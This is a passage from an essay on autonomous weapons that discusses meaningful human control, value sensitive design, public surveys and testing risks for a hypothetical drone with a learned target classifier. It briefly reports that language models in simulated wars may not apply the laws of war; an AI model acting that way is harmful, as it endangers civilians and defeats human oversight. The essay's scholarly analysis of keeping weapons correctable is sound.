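| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve each attack | If states agree, for targets chosen during planning, or for crewed targets in places such as deserts without civilians |
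| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | If states agree, for purely defensive weapons against objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Never, unless the limits are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target |

Under one proposed rule, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (level 4). The Phalanx, which only defends ships against missiles, meets both conditions on the open sea with no civilian traffic nearby. In a busy harbour it would fail the second condition, and a person would have to choose each target (level 1 or 2). If engineers replaced its written criteria with a learned classifier, this would also count in favour of level 1 or 2, even at sea, because learning makes a weapon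 less predictable.

The example drone is an offensive weapon that circles over farmland for two hours, using a learned classifier to look for crewed vehicles. No exception in these rules covers it, so a person would have to choose each target, but the drone is designed to operate at level 5. Over an empty desert, it might qualify for level 3 if states agreed, though its classifier and long search would count against it.

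The drone's defenders could point out that its area and time are limited. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "boxed autonomy" and usually find it insufficient. They would accept a salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks, because a person has chosen those tanks, but not the British Brimstone missile's mode for finding targets itself within a marked area. The British military also found this mode too permissive in Afghanistan. It was the only mode in an early version of Brimstone and did not comply with the British rules of engagement there, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

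These rules create a military weakness. If a person must approve every attack, an enemy can disable the drone by jamming its radio link. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet control requirements, and proposes replacing the idea of human control with human command. Commanders do give orders to soldiers they cannot watch, but a soldier out of radio contact can recognise a white flag, and calling the relationship "command" does not give the drone that ability.

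### Four properties that engineers can work on

Tracking and tracing do not specify what an engineer should build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives four properties from them that are more practical, using self-driving cars and automated hiring as examples. The table applies these properties to the drone.

| Property | What it requires | The example drone |
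| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral operational design domain | An explicit statement of where the system can work and where it ought to, and a way to keep it within those bounds | Engineers can enforce the area and time limits, but the drone cannot detect a surrender or a nearby apartment block |
| Compatible representations | People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The commander means "enemy armour", while the classifier responds to features that nobody has fully identified |
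| Ability and authority | People who bear responsibility have the power and the skill to act on it | The commander can refuse to release the drone but cannot correct it afterwards |
| Explicit links | Every action of the AI leads back to the people whose decisions caused it, and they knew their responsibility when they decided | Records can show who labelled the pictures, approved the classifier and chose the area, but not whether those people felt responsible |

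The requirement of ability and authority implies that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Giving a person the final say is therefore not enough for meaningful human control. A driver who has stopped paying attention still has authority over a self-driving car but has lost much of the ability to control it. Similarly, a commander who may release the drone anywhere but knows how it performs only over summer farmland has more authority than ability.

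Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They treat each as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. The list is therefore better for finding faults in a weapon than for approving one. Engineers could use it to identify specific improvements to the drone, such as storing a record elsewhere because the drone may not survive. They could also document their design choices in a values hierarchy. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that moral limits are the hardest to enforce.

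### Does working with the machine erode control?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that having an operator approve each of the drone's attacks would restore control, because working with AI-supported weapons weakens the abilities that control depends on.

Part of the argument is psychological. People handle routine tasks with quick, automatic reasoning, which tends to ignore doubt and missing evidence, and they are prone to automation bias. Schwarz also argues that operators can intervene sensibly only when a situation fits a mental model they have built from experience. An operator who knows a human commander's background and prejudices may recognise when to challenge an order, but few operators know a classifier's training data that well. A system that produces targets in seconds makes both problems worse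 by pushing people to act before they deliberate. Schwarz fears that soldiers who rarely make hard moral decisions themselves will eventually lose the skill.

The earlier drone example shows how this could happen. Where half the vehicles were military, 98% of the flagged vehicles were military too. An operator who approved 50 flags there without looking would be right about 49 times, and would soon learn that checking rarely changes the result. If the army then moved the drone to the area where only one vehicle in a hundred was military, two out of three flags would be wrong, but the operator would be used to approving them without checking.

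Schwarz concedes that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the psychological limits. But AI systems need frequent updates, and each one can make the operator's mental model out of date. Retraining the classifier every few weeks can therefore create this problem, as well as the need to test it again.

One reply is that Schwarz looks for control in the operator, when much of it lies with the people who design the weapon and plan its use. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, and argues that debating only the operator's role would overlook the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a latecomer, who can control only what the design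 allows. Developers have weeks to study a confusing picture of a harvester, while an operator has seconds. Ekelhof's pilot also had little to decide, but people elsewhere had examined the target carefully.

The reply is convincing about speed but only partly convincing about judgement. Developers and planners increasingly use AI tools themselves, so they could acquire the same habits. Moving control earlier also cannot help with facts that appear only during the attack, such as a crew climbing out of a tank with their hands up.

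Schwarz's evidence is stronger for automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades, than for the claim that weapon operators lose moral skill over time. Schwarz offers no measurements of that loss. An army could at least test whether its operators still exercise judgement. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert fake images of weapons into scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a training version of the drone's display could insert harvesters labelled "military" and count how many the operators approve.

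## Whose values should guide the design, and what do people choose?

Even if people kept full control of the example drone, someone would have to decide how to weigh a mistaken attack against a missed tank, and soldiers and local farmers may disagree. Designers using VSD are supposed to find out what both groups value, but they can rarely ask the farmers, and it is not obvious how much weight each group's answer should have.

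### The people a drone affects

Friedman (2017), in a collection of VSD methods, lists how to identify stakeholders, and how to justify that choice, among the questions designers are likely to face. For the example drone, a first list might look like this:

| Stakeholders | What is at stake for them | Can designers consult them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commanders, planners and operators | A weapon they can rely on and answer for | Yes, if the military allows it |
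| Friendly soldiers nearby | Protection from enemy tanks, and the risk of friendly fire | Yes, if the military allows it |
| Citizens of the state that owns the drone | Their security, their taxes and what the army does in their name | Yes, but not about secret details |
| Civilians under the drone | Their lives, vehicles and harvest | Rarely, because nobody may know yet where it will fly |
| Ambulance crews and aid workers | Their safety and access to the wounded | Partly, through humanitarian organisations |
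| Enemy vehicle crews | Their lives, and the chance to surrender | Almost never during a war |

Only the commanders, planners and operators use the drone. Everyone else is an indirect stakeholder, including the enemy crews.

The law protects enemy crews who surrender or are wounded, so some of their interests bear on the design of a drone meant to attack them, although no army will accommodate their wish never to be hit. The designers need to know, for instance, how soldiers inside a closed vehicle would try to surrender and whether the drone's camera could see it. Veterans of other wars could tell them. The army might then want to keep the answer secret, since an enemy who knows which signal stops the drone can fake that signal.

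Researchers often settle for the stakeholders they can reach. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) applied VSD to these weapons without a full stakeholder analysis, and acknowledged choosing the general public and military personnel because both were available. That is understandable in a master's thesis, but an army designing a real weapon would have less excuse for choosing stakeholders this way.

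### Secrecy and absence

A VSD team is supposed to move back and forth between values and technology. With a weapon, security rules may let outsiders discuss values at the start but keep them from seeing the classifier, its training images and its test results. Designers can get around this by discussing a hypothetical weapon, or by meeting each group separately so that secrets do not spread. But a farmer who discusses a hypothetical drone can only say that tractors matter, and can't object that the actual classifier flags one in nine combine harvesters. If the groups never meet, they can't argue with each other, and the designers alone decide how to settle their conflicts.

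The army has a good reason to keep secret which vehicles the classifier confuses, because a list of them would help an enemy hide tanks or trick the drone into attacking civilians. But civilians would need the same list to object. A partial solution would be to give security clearance to a few people whose job is to argue for the civilians, though the public would have to trust them without seeing what they saw.

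*An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) notes that permission to interview military personnel is also hard to get, especially across several countries, and surveys scholars and policymakers instead. It warns against guessing what soldiers would say. In a 2020 study, trainee officers in Australia rated reducing harm to civilians almost as highly as reducing harm to their own side.

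Many engineers don't want to take part in designing these weapons. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that the same paper cites, 58% strongly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for military surveillance and 6% for military logistics. The paper criticizes such opposition for discouraging researchers from openly considering military values, though some opponents presumably intend that effect.

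The civilians living where the drone will be used are the hardest to reach, because engineers may finish the classifier years before anyone knows where the war will be. The engineers could interview refugees, aid workers, and farmers from places where armies have already used drones. These people know things that designers may not, for example that families flee on tractors or that farmers harvest at night with their lights on. But they cannot agree to a risk on behalf of civilians in the next war.

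### Moral values or mere preferences?

Even if the designers consulted everyone, they could end up with bad values, because people can consider bad things important and VSD's definition of a value does not exclude them. Suppose most villagers along a road dislike a minority who drive an unusual kind of van, and would accept more mistaken attacks on vans in exchange for fewer on their own cars. If the designers went by the number of people holding each opinion, the minority would face more mistaken attacks.

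The philosophers Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued in 2018 that VSD cannot rule this out because it lacks an ethical theory. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* sets out two parts of this criticism: designers may adopt stakeholders' values without asking whether anyone should hold them, and they have no moral justification for ranking conflicting values.

Jacobs and Huldtgren suggest adding mid-level principles, which are more specific than a whole moral theory but more general than a rule for one case. In medical ethics, for example, doctors who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that they should avoid harming patients. Similarly, people with different theories could agree that nobody should bear a greater risk because of their ethnic group, and that would protect the people in the vans. Such principles are less helpful when they conflict. "Protect your own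 soldiers" and "do not endanger civilians" are both reasonable, but neither includes a numerical weight for deciding between them.

Other critics want a complete theory. Capability sensitive design judges a technology by what people are able to do and be, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen. On this view, farmers who stay out of their fields because a drone is overhead have lost something even if the drone never fires, and an accuracy figure would not measure that loss. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn prefer virtue ethics, which starts from good character and practice. In *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, Umbrello replies that VSD can incorporate their ideas without being replaced by them.

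VSD's defenders can also point out that its founders believed a few values, including justice, apply everywhere. Justice would presumably protect the minority in the vans. This answers the charge that VSD has no ethical commitments, but it leaves designers without guidance on what justice requires when making soldiers safer puts farmers in more danger.

The critics' approach also has a problem, because whoever chooses the ethical theory imposes it on stakeholders who reject it. A utilitarian team and a team that starts from rights would build different drones, and each would reject the other's justification. Umbrello proposed starting from the laws of war, which avoids that dispute. But the law does not specify an error rate for a classifier, so designers still face much of the original problem.

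### The dictates of public conscience

The laws of war give public opinion some standing. Under the Martens Clause, people remain protected in cases that no treaty settles by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause was introduced at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I repeats it.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the law's reference to public conscience in support of a ban, and point to opposition from scientists, faith leaders and technology workers. Supporters of VSD can use the same reference as a reason to bring society's values into the design, not only those of soldiers and manufacturers. On this view, the reference makes asking the public more than market research.

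However, the clause is a weak basis for any particular design. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself. It also doesn't specify whose conscience counts or how to measure it, and poll results differ. In a 2019 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In the Australian study described below, 33% opposed autonomous systems that can select and attack targets. The two polls covered different countries and worded their questions differently, so it's hard to know which caused the gap. If the wording did, the answers seem less firm than a "dictate" of conscience.

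The risk researcher Seth Baum lists three decisions that someone must make before a machine can follow society's views: whose views to include, how to identify them, and how to combine them. Training a program on people's moral judgements still requires someone to choose the people and the method.

The last decision alone can change the drone. Suppose that ten soldiers think a mistaken attack is 9 times as bad as a missed target, and ten farmers think it is 999 times as bad. As in the earlier calculation, these weights give probability thresholds of 0.9 for the soldiers and 0.999 for the farmers (in general, *w*/(*w* + 1) for a weight *w*). The designers could combine the two views in several ways:

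| Method | Resulting threshold | Mistaken attacks accepted at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the two thresholds | about 0.95 | 5 in 100 |
| Take the geometric mean of the weights (about 95) | about 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Take the ordinary mean of the weights (504) | about 0.998 | 2 in 1,000 |

Each averaging method counts every soldier and farmer equally, yet the first allows 25 times as many mistaken attacks as the last. A survey cannot settle which average the designers should use.

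### What 1,980 Australians chose

An Australian project made people choose, whereas ordinary surveys let them call everything important. The project, reported in *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023), began with an online meeting of stakeholders, who were concerned about the environment and about geopolitical and economic stability. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and members of non-governmental organisations helped choose two machines for a public survey, an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs.

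The survey ran from March to May 2023, and its results appeared in 2024. The researchers recruited 1,980 people from an online panel, aiming to match the Australian population in age, gender and education. They used participatory value evaluation, which the Dutch government had used to consult citizens on Covid-19 policy. Participants see a list of options with their costs, choose within a fixed budget and explain their choices in writing. In this survey, the budget covered about a quarter of what was on offer.

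The researchers first asked participants directly whether they supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 54% did while 33% did not. All participants, including those who were opposed, then designed both machines.

The submarine could detonate a mine by itself if it was 99% sure that it had found one. Participants moved four sliders, for human control, better sensors, extra batteries and parts from Australia and its allies. Their choices for human control were:

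| Human control over the submarine | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 31% |
| Permission needed when the submarine is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| Permission always needed | 6% |
| Permission always needed, with hourly monitoring | 1% |

Participants increased human control less often than any of the other three values. Only 22% left the sensors as they were, and 24% added no local parts.

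The researchers then used a statistical method to group people who made similar choices. The largest group, 69% of participants, spent a little on everything. Another 15% put most of their money into batteries and almost none into human control, while 8% did roughly the opposite. The remaining 9% changed nothing, perhaps because the sliders confused them or they did not take the survey seriously.

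Participants could accept or reject each of seven features for the bomb-dropping drone. Video recording of the bombings was the most popular at 40%, followed by an emergency communication system at 39% and extra battery power at 32%. Fewer participants chose human-assisted decisions (28%), a clasp that would let the drone spread seeds (18%), or a mode in which drones work as a swarm (10%).

The same method sorted the drone designers into three groups:

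| | Group 1 (58% of participants) | Group 2 (23%) | Group 3 (19%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose human-assisted decisions | 0% | 44% | 99% |
| Chose video recording | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Supported autonomous systems when asked directly | 59% | 49% | 45% |

The method forms the groups from people's choices, so the large differences in the first row are expected. The last row shows that almost half of the people in Group 3 supported autonomous systems and still paid to have a human involved. In Group 1, about four in ten did not say they supported such systems, but none of them spent anything on human-assisted decisions. A person's general opinion of autonomous weapons is therefore a poor guide to the weapon they would design.

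The 28% suggests that human-assisted decisions were neither especially popular nor especially unpopular, so it should not be read as a vote against human control. If participants could buy two of the seven features and picked them at random, about 29% would choose each feature. This comparison is rough because the features had different prices.

The format of the tasks probably mattered as well. Roughly 69% of participants added some human control to the submarine and only 28% to the drone, even though many wrote that people should be involved when a weapon carries bombs over places where others live, and that this matters less deep under water. This is probably because the submarine's slider let them add a little control, while the drone's feature was all or nothing. The researchers caution against comparing the two tasks directly.

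The reasons participants wrote down are at least as useful as the percentages. People who bought batteries and sensors mostly thought a machine that works well needs less supervision. Those who wanted human control often distrusted the technology, and one worried the drone might bomb a party boat. Many mentioned Australia's distance from its allies, so people in another country might well choose differently.

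The researchers had also expected video recording to express accountability. Some participants did mention war crimes, but many wanted recordings to check that the drone had hit the right target or to improve the drone later. If the researchers had counted only the clicks, they would have credited many participants with a value they did not have in mind.

The study's main weakness as evidence about weapons with learned components is that the researchers told participants the drone had proved that it strikes the intended target in 98% of cases. Participants didn't have to consider whether that figure would hold in a new place or after engineers retrained the software, and anyone who trusted it could sensibly spend the money on batteries. Shaya's radar networks performed poorly in new scenes, so assuming that accuracy will hold can hide a serious problem.

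In the submarine task, the 61% who wanted the submarine to ask permission below 99% certainty were similarly assuming that its certainty estimates are accurate. If those estimates are too high, it could detonate the wrong object without asking. A follow-up study could give all participants the 98% figure, tell only some of them that it came from tests in different terrain, and compare how many in each group choose human involvement.

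The study is also limited as evidence of support for such weapons because the Australian government funded it through a defence research centre, and because participants could improve the drones but not choose to have none.

### Dutch defence staff and a panel of experts

Verdiesen instead asked whether people see an autonomous weapon as having something like a mind, and how this relates to values such as trust and human dignity. The final survey had 239 respondents, of whom 149 were Dutch military personnel. The other 90 were civilians who also worked for the Ministry of Defence, so they hardly represent the general public.

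Each respondent read one of three versions of a story in which a drone protects a military convoy and its attack causes unintended harm. In the first version, a person operated the drone. In the second, the drone was autonomous, and in the third, it could also weigh pros and cons and make its own choices. Respondents credited the autonomous drone in the second version with significantly more thought, free will and ability to set and achieve goals than the human-operated drone. Verdiesen had expected military personnel to see that autonomous drone as just another tool.

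Participants also had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone, supported it more, thought it showed more respect for human dignity and felt less anxious about it. The events in the story were the same, which suggests that people care about who makes the decision as well as the result. Verdiesen found no significant difference in how fair participants considered the attacks.

The first version had 64 respondents and the second had 96, possibly because some people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons gave up when they got a story about an ordinary drone. If so, the people who stayed may have differed from those who left.

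An earlier pilot with 709 people is more relevant to learned components. Verdiesen told some of them that the weapon could learn from its mistakes, and others that it was sometimes unpredictable. Both groups blamed the commander much less when the weapon made a mistake. Verdiesen suspected that they shifted the blame to the drone but did not pursue the question in the final survey.

If this result holds up, it is a reason not to take moral guidance from surveys. A commander who releases a weapon they know is unpredictable arguably does something worse than one who releases a reliable weapon that fails. Public sympathy for the first commander would not change that, and an army that based its accountability system on such survey answers would excuse the commanders it most needs to question.

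Surveys record what people think before discussing the matter. Two later online panels tested whether discussion would change people's minds. The organisers invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, 14 took part, and 12 gave usable answers. They included researchers, policymakers, people from industry and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and one person from a non-governmental organisation.

The experts considered a drone that protects soldiers while they clear bombs from a road. It detects movement behind a rock and can respond in several ways:

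- A: It recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers.
- B: It recognises weapons and asks permission to attack.
- C: It recognises weapons and attacks.
- D: It identifies three people as enemies by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks.
- E: It identifies them in the same way and asks permission to attack.
- F: None of these is acceptable.

Each expert ranked the options, discussed the values involved with the others and ranked them again. The organisers added up the ranks to get a group order, which was A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion and A, B, E, D, C, F afterwards. The experts clearly preferred a drone that warns or asks to one that attacks by itself.

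The evidence is weak for the organisers' conclusion that discussion changes people's views. When one person swaps two neighbouring options, the gap between those options' totals changes by two points, so a single expert could have reversed C and D if the totals were close. Most of the experts said they had not changed their order or had not meant to.

They also disagreed about the number 99%. Military participants thought that it made the drone more reliable, but an expert in computer vision thought 99% too uncertain and did not see the addition as an improvement. Both cared about reliability, but they judged the same option differently because they knew different amounts about classifiers. This is a reason to explain learned components to stakeholders before asking for their preferences.

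### One value, different designs

People can also agree on a value but want different things from it. *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* reports a 2021 survey of 48 scholars and policymakers, nearly all living in the Asia-Pacific. Ten were from Australia, ten from the United States and 20 from South-East Asia. The researchers had contacted about 132 people.

In one question, an autonomous system working within its maker's specifications mistakenly attacks a civilian vehicle. Respondents ranked who should bear responsibility. Overall, 56.7% put the manufacturer among the top three, 56.3% the system's designers and 47% the commander who ordered its use. Most put the lawyers who reviewed the weapon near the bottom.

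The answers differed by country. Most Australians and Americans held the makers highly responsible, and no Australian put the commander first. About two-thirds of Indonesians and Singaporeans placed the commander in the top three. Among Singaporeans, 75% placed politicians in the top three, compared with 30% of Australians.

The paper suggests that an Australian team asked to build in accountability might concentrate on quality control and technical standards, while an Indonesian team might concentrate on the training and legal supervision of commanders. Each could truthfully say it had done what the other asked. An army that bought the other country's drone might then find that nobody had provided the safeguard it was relying on.

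This worry is plausible, but the survey is too small to be strong evidence for it. Judging by the percentages, only about 34 people answered the question, so the difference between manufacturer and designers is probably due to rounding. The 20 South-East Asian respondents came from several countries, so 75% of Singaporeans could be three people out of four. The paper also acknowledges that respondents may share the same values but live under different laws, for instance where courts hold manufacturers more strictly liable.

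Respondents did agree that military transparency matters for the ethical use of these weapons, with 72% calling it important and another 22% somewhat important. When they ranked six ways to achieve it, the most common first choice was prompt public disclosure that a military had deployed autonomous systems. Such disclosure would tell a VSD team much less than it needs to know about a classifier, though many armies may be unwilling to publish even that.

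### What stated preferences can justify

Designers can learn from these studies without treating the results as votes. The studies can reveal concerns the team had not thought of and mistakes about what a feature means to people. They can also show whether soldiers will trust a weapon enough to use it, and whether they will trust it so much that they don't check it. However, all of the studies date from 2023 or earlier, and opinions about AI may have changed a great deal since then.

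It is harder to say when a preference justifies a design. Citizens can reasonably decide how to spend their own taxes, whether to use Australian or imported batteries, and what risks their own army should take to protect them. But a majority of them cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in another country, and none of these studies sought out people who live where such a drone might fly.

One could object that VSD demands something no army has ever done, because democracies have always chosen weapons without asking foreign civilians. The objection has some force, but armies could do without the farmer's consent only because the farmer's protection comes from the law and from moral limits that apply whatever the attackers' public wants. Public preferences can properly decide between designs that respect those limits equally well.

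The Australian drone task mixed the two kinds of choice. Participants spent a single budget on both human-assisted decisions, which may protect the people under the drone, and batteries, which mainly help the mission. Designers could instead first fix a standard of civilian protection that they can defend to those civilians, then let the public decide how to spend the rest of the budget. If the drone uses a learned classifier, designers would also need evidence other than a survey to show that it meets this standard where the army deploys it.

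## How can value sensitive design be adapted to a weapon that learns?

Fixing a standard of civilian protection before weighing other aims fits a version of VSD that Umbrello and van de Poel adapted to systems that learn. They proposed three changes:

- Designers use a ready-made set of seven principles for AI as norms, the middle level of a values hierarchy.
- They separate the values that a design should promote from the values that it must respect.
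- They go on designing for as long as the system is in use, monitoring it and changing it when it goes wrong.

The third change responds most directly to learning, because a component that met every requirement on delivery can later stop embodying a value. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrated their method with a German app that collected health data during the Covid-19 pandemic. The changes need some reworking for weapons, because people cannot opt out of being under a drone the way they could decline to install the app.

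### Promoting a value or respecting it

A promoted value is a criterion that designers try to meet as far as possible, while a respected value is a constraint that every acceptable design must meet. Umbrello and van de Poel took the promoted values, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They took the respected values of human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability from a European Union expert group. They wanted both kinds because a system that only avoids harm may do no good, and a company can use a good cause to excuse a system that violates basic principles.

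The difference can decide which drone an army gets. Suppose engineers compare two settings of the example drone and count what each would attack among 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles:

| Setting | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 600 | 1 |
| Permissive | 900 | 5 |

The permissive setting hits 300 more targets and makes four more mistaken attacks. If civilian protection is only a promoted value, the permissive setting is better whenever a mistaken attack counts for less than 75 missed targets. The soldiers in the earlier example, who gave a mistaken attack a weight of 9, would choose the permissive setting, and the farmers, who gave it 999, would choose the cautious one. But if a constraint allows at most 1 mistaken attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles, the permissive setting is ruled out no matter how many more targets it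 hits.

The team still has to choose the limit of 1 in 1,000, but it can do so before knowing how many tanks the weapon will miss as a result. Anyone who later wants the weapon to miss fewer tanks has to change the limit openly.

The doctoral thesis *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) applies the scheme to autonomous weapons that fly. It replaces the development goals with the laws of war, so distinction and proportionality become values to promote "as much as possible". That standard is too weak for distinction, which prohibits attacks on civilians outright. The thesis also uses "respected" and "promoted" inconsistently, at one point describing the respected values as values to promote. For the example drone, it makes more sense to treat civilian protection as the respected value and military usefulness as the promoted one.

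Umbrello also suggests that designers of aerial weapons might not need to prioritize distinction in the technical requirements, because planners deal with it in the pre-mission briefing. That would work for the F-16 pilot, whose target is fixed, but not for a drone that finds its own targets.

### Which of the seven principles fit a weapon?

The principles come from *How to Design AI for Social Good*, in which Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) studied 27 civilian projects, including software that plans patrols against poachers. They think designers should consider every principle and leave one out only for a "clear, demonstrable, and morally defensible reason". The table sorts the principles for the example drone.

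| Principle | What it asks of designers | Fit with the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could refute, and test in steps from the laboratory outwards | Good, but the last steps are lethal |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Stop misleading cues from driving decisions, and sometimes hide how inputs affect outputs | Good, since enemies will disguise their vehicles |
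| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Consult the people affected, and let users ignore or change what the system does | Good for operators, none for people under attack |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain the system in terms that suit each person, and reveal its goal | Good for commanders and investigators, partial for civilians |
| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Use personal data only as far as people have consented | Poor, since consent to data use does not protect anyone from attack |
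| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and their proxies, unless safety or inclusion requires them | Good as a check on who suffers from the errors |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people able to decide what things mean | Poor, since the classifier decides what counts as a target |

Testability carries over best to a weapon that learns. Floridi and colleagues point out that tests can show that a system is untrustworthy but never that it is trustworthy, because nobody can test it in every situation. The developers of the anti-poaching software assumed fairly flat ground and learned only in field trials that their best patrol routes were wrong. Rangers could walk around an obstacle, but a similar hidden assumption in the drone, for instance that only military vehicles run on tracks, could kill someone before anyone noticed it.

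The principle about manipulation is to avoid relying on cues that merely accompany the thing of interest, like the mud under the tanks, and to keep the system's workings secret where people could exploit them. For example, a teacher who knew that a program judged classes by their maths grades could inflate the grades. For the drone, engineers should prefer cues that an enemy cannot easily fake and that civilian vehicles do not share.

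The principle of user choice works when a system offers help. For example, one program in the study by Floridi and colleagues reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine, and repeats the reminder later if they decline it. In Umbrello's thesis, the same principle leads to a manual override, or "kill switch", for the weapon. An override is worth having, but it gives the choice to the person using the weapon, not the person targeted. The closest that person can come to declining an attack is to surrender, which the example drone cannot recognise.

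Consent fails for a similar reason. Engineers could remove faces from the drone's pictures, much as hospital researchers used depth images to monitor hand washing without identifying staff. That would protect the villagers' privacy but not their lives. Armies do not ask for consent from the people they might hit, so the design constraints must protect the farmers instead, and engineers need better evidence that those constraints hold.

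Explaining a weapon's decisions requires more care than explaining those of a civilian system. Floridi and colleagues describe software that helped homeless shelters choose which young people to teach about HIV. Its researchers considered omitting the calculation behind the choice from their explanations, because shelter staff were more familiar with other concepts. A commander may need a similarly simplified explanation, but an investigator needs to know what actually caused the weapon's decision.

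The last principle is the hardest to apply to the drone. Floridi and colleagues conclude that AI should help people make sense of things and should not do it for them. Software that predicts from past cases what a court will count as a "violation" may be useful to lawyers, but if courts let it define the word, judges could no longer refine its meaning. Similarly, during the drone's two-hour flight, "military" means whatever the classifier labels as military. Umbrello turns this principle into requirements for interpretable models and a dictionary of variables and datasets. These would help people understand the drone's decisions, but the drone would still make them.

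### Who bears the risk of a lethal trial?

Floridi and colleagues describe incremental deployment as a cycle in which developers test the most critical requirements in a protected setting, move to wider settings if the system passes, and stay ready to halt at any stage. Developers should test software in the real world only if it is safe. Umbrello and van de Poel compare this process to trials of a new drug, which begin with a few people and gradually include more.

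Even after earlier tests, the first armed flight of a drone that learns is partly an experiment on people who, unlike participants in a drug trial, have not agreed to it. Engineers can start on a firing range with empty vehicles, then fly the drone unarmed over a real area while it reports what it would have attacked. The people below would be under surveillance but not in danger of attack. However, unarmed flights do not show how people behave once the drone starts killing. Enemy crews may hide among civilian traffic, and frightened drivers may do things that no test recorded.

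More unarmed flights make that experiment less dangerous. Suppose that the drone has met 300 civilian vehicles in independent unarmed trials without a mistake, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1 in 100. If the true rate is that high and the first armed mission meets 200 civilian vehicles, the probability of at least one mistaken attack is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

After 3,000 unarmed trials without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate is about 1 in 1,000, and the probability of at least one mistake in 200 trials falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. These are worst cases, but 18% is still a high chance of killing someone during testing.

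Defenders can reply that the army would otherwise use artillery, which might endanger the farmers more. If that is true, a trial of the drone could reduce the farmers' risk. But the army would have to show what it would have done without the drone, because a new weapon can also lead it to attack where it would otherwise have held back.

Some officials want less testing before use. Umbrello quotes William Roper, a former head of acquisition for the US Air Force, who thought it better to "let the AI start doing and learning". Umbrello rejects this, arguing that no emergency like a pandemic justifies skipping small trials and war games. An army that is losing a war would disagree, but the people who judged the need urgent would probably not be the ones who bore the extra risk.

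### Keeping a weapon correctable

Even careful trials will miss some problems. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) gives three reasons: designers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could have had, or the outcome may depend on events that have not happened yet. Designing for human values mainly helps with carelessness. Van de Poel therefore proposes adding meta-values, which apply to how a system changes over time rather than directly to what it does. The main candidates are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability.

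Engineers should build in meta-values as hard constraints that the system's learning cannot alter. For instance, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore one. These constraints are meant to keep the system correctable when it has effects nobody expected.

Van de Poel considers a rival approach, machine ethics, which would give the system moral reasoning to keep its own development within bounds. He objects that nobody knows how to build this and that the added complexity would probably cause more surprises. Language models can now pass exams on the laws of war, but Drinkall's simulated wars showed that they may not apply those laws.

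Fairness and avoiding harm are not on the list of meta-values, because what counts as fair or harmful depends on the context and may change. Van de Poel would handle them as ordinary values. Meta-values therefore cannot protect civilians by themselves, because a drone could record every change, store every version and still attack harvesters.

Reversibility is also less useful in a weapon than in an app. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse the system's evolution, not all its consequences. Restoring last month's classifier can prevent further deaths but cannot undo earlier ones. If a fleet of drones encounters 10,000 civilian vehicles a day and a bad update makes it attack 1 in 1,000, it will make ten mistaken attacks each day until someone notices. Being able to reload the old version in an hour helps little if the army takes two weeks to discover the problem. If the terrain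 changed while the classifier stayed the same, there may be no earlier version that works better.

Van de Poel also wants designers to leave people room to intervene, but accepts limits when the added safety is worth the lost freedom. A chain saw, for example, will not run unless the user also presses a switch on the rear handle. People in the field could always shrink the drone's area, shorten its flight or ground it, but they could not expand its area or lower its threshold without going back to the officials who approved it. An enemy who broke into the radio link could then ground the drone, a military loss, but could not send it over a town.

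### One design cycle for the example drone

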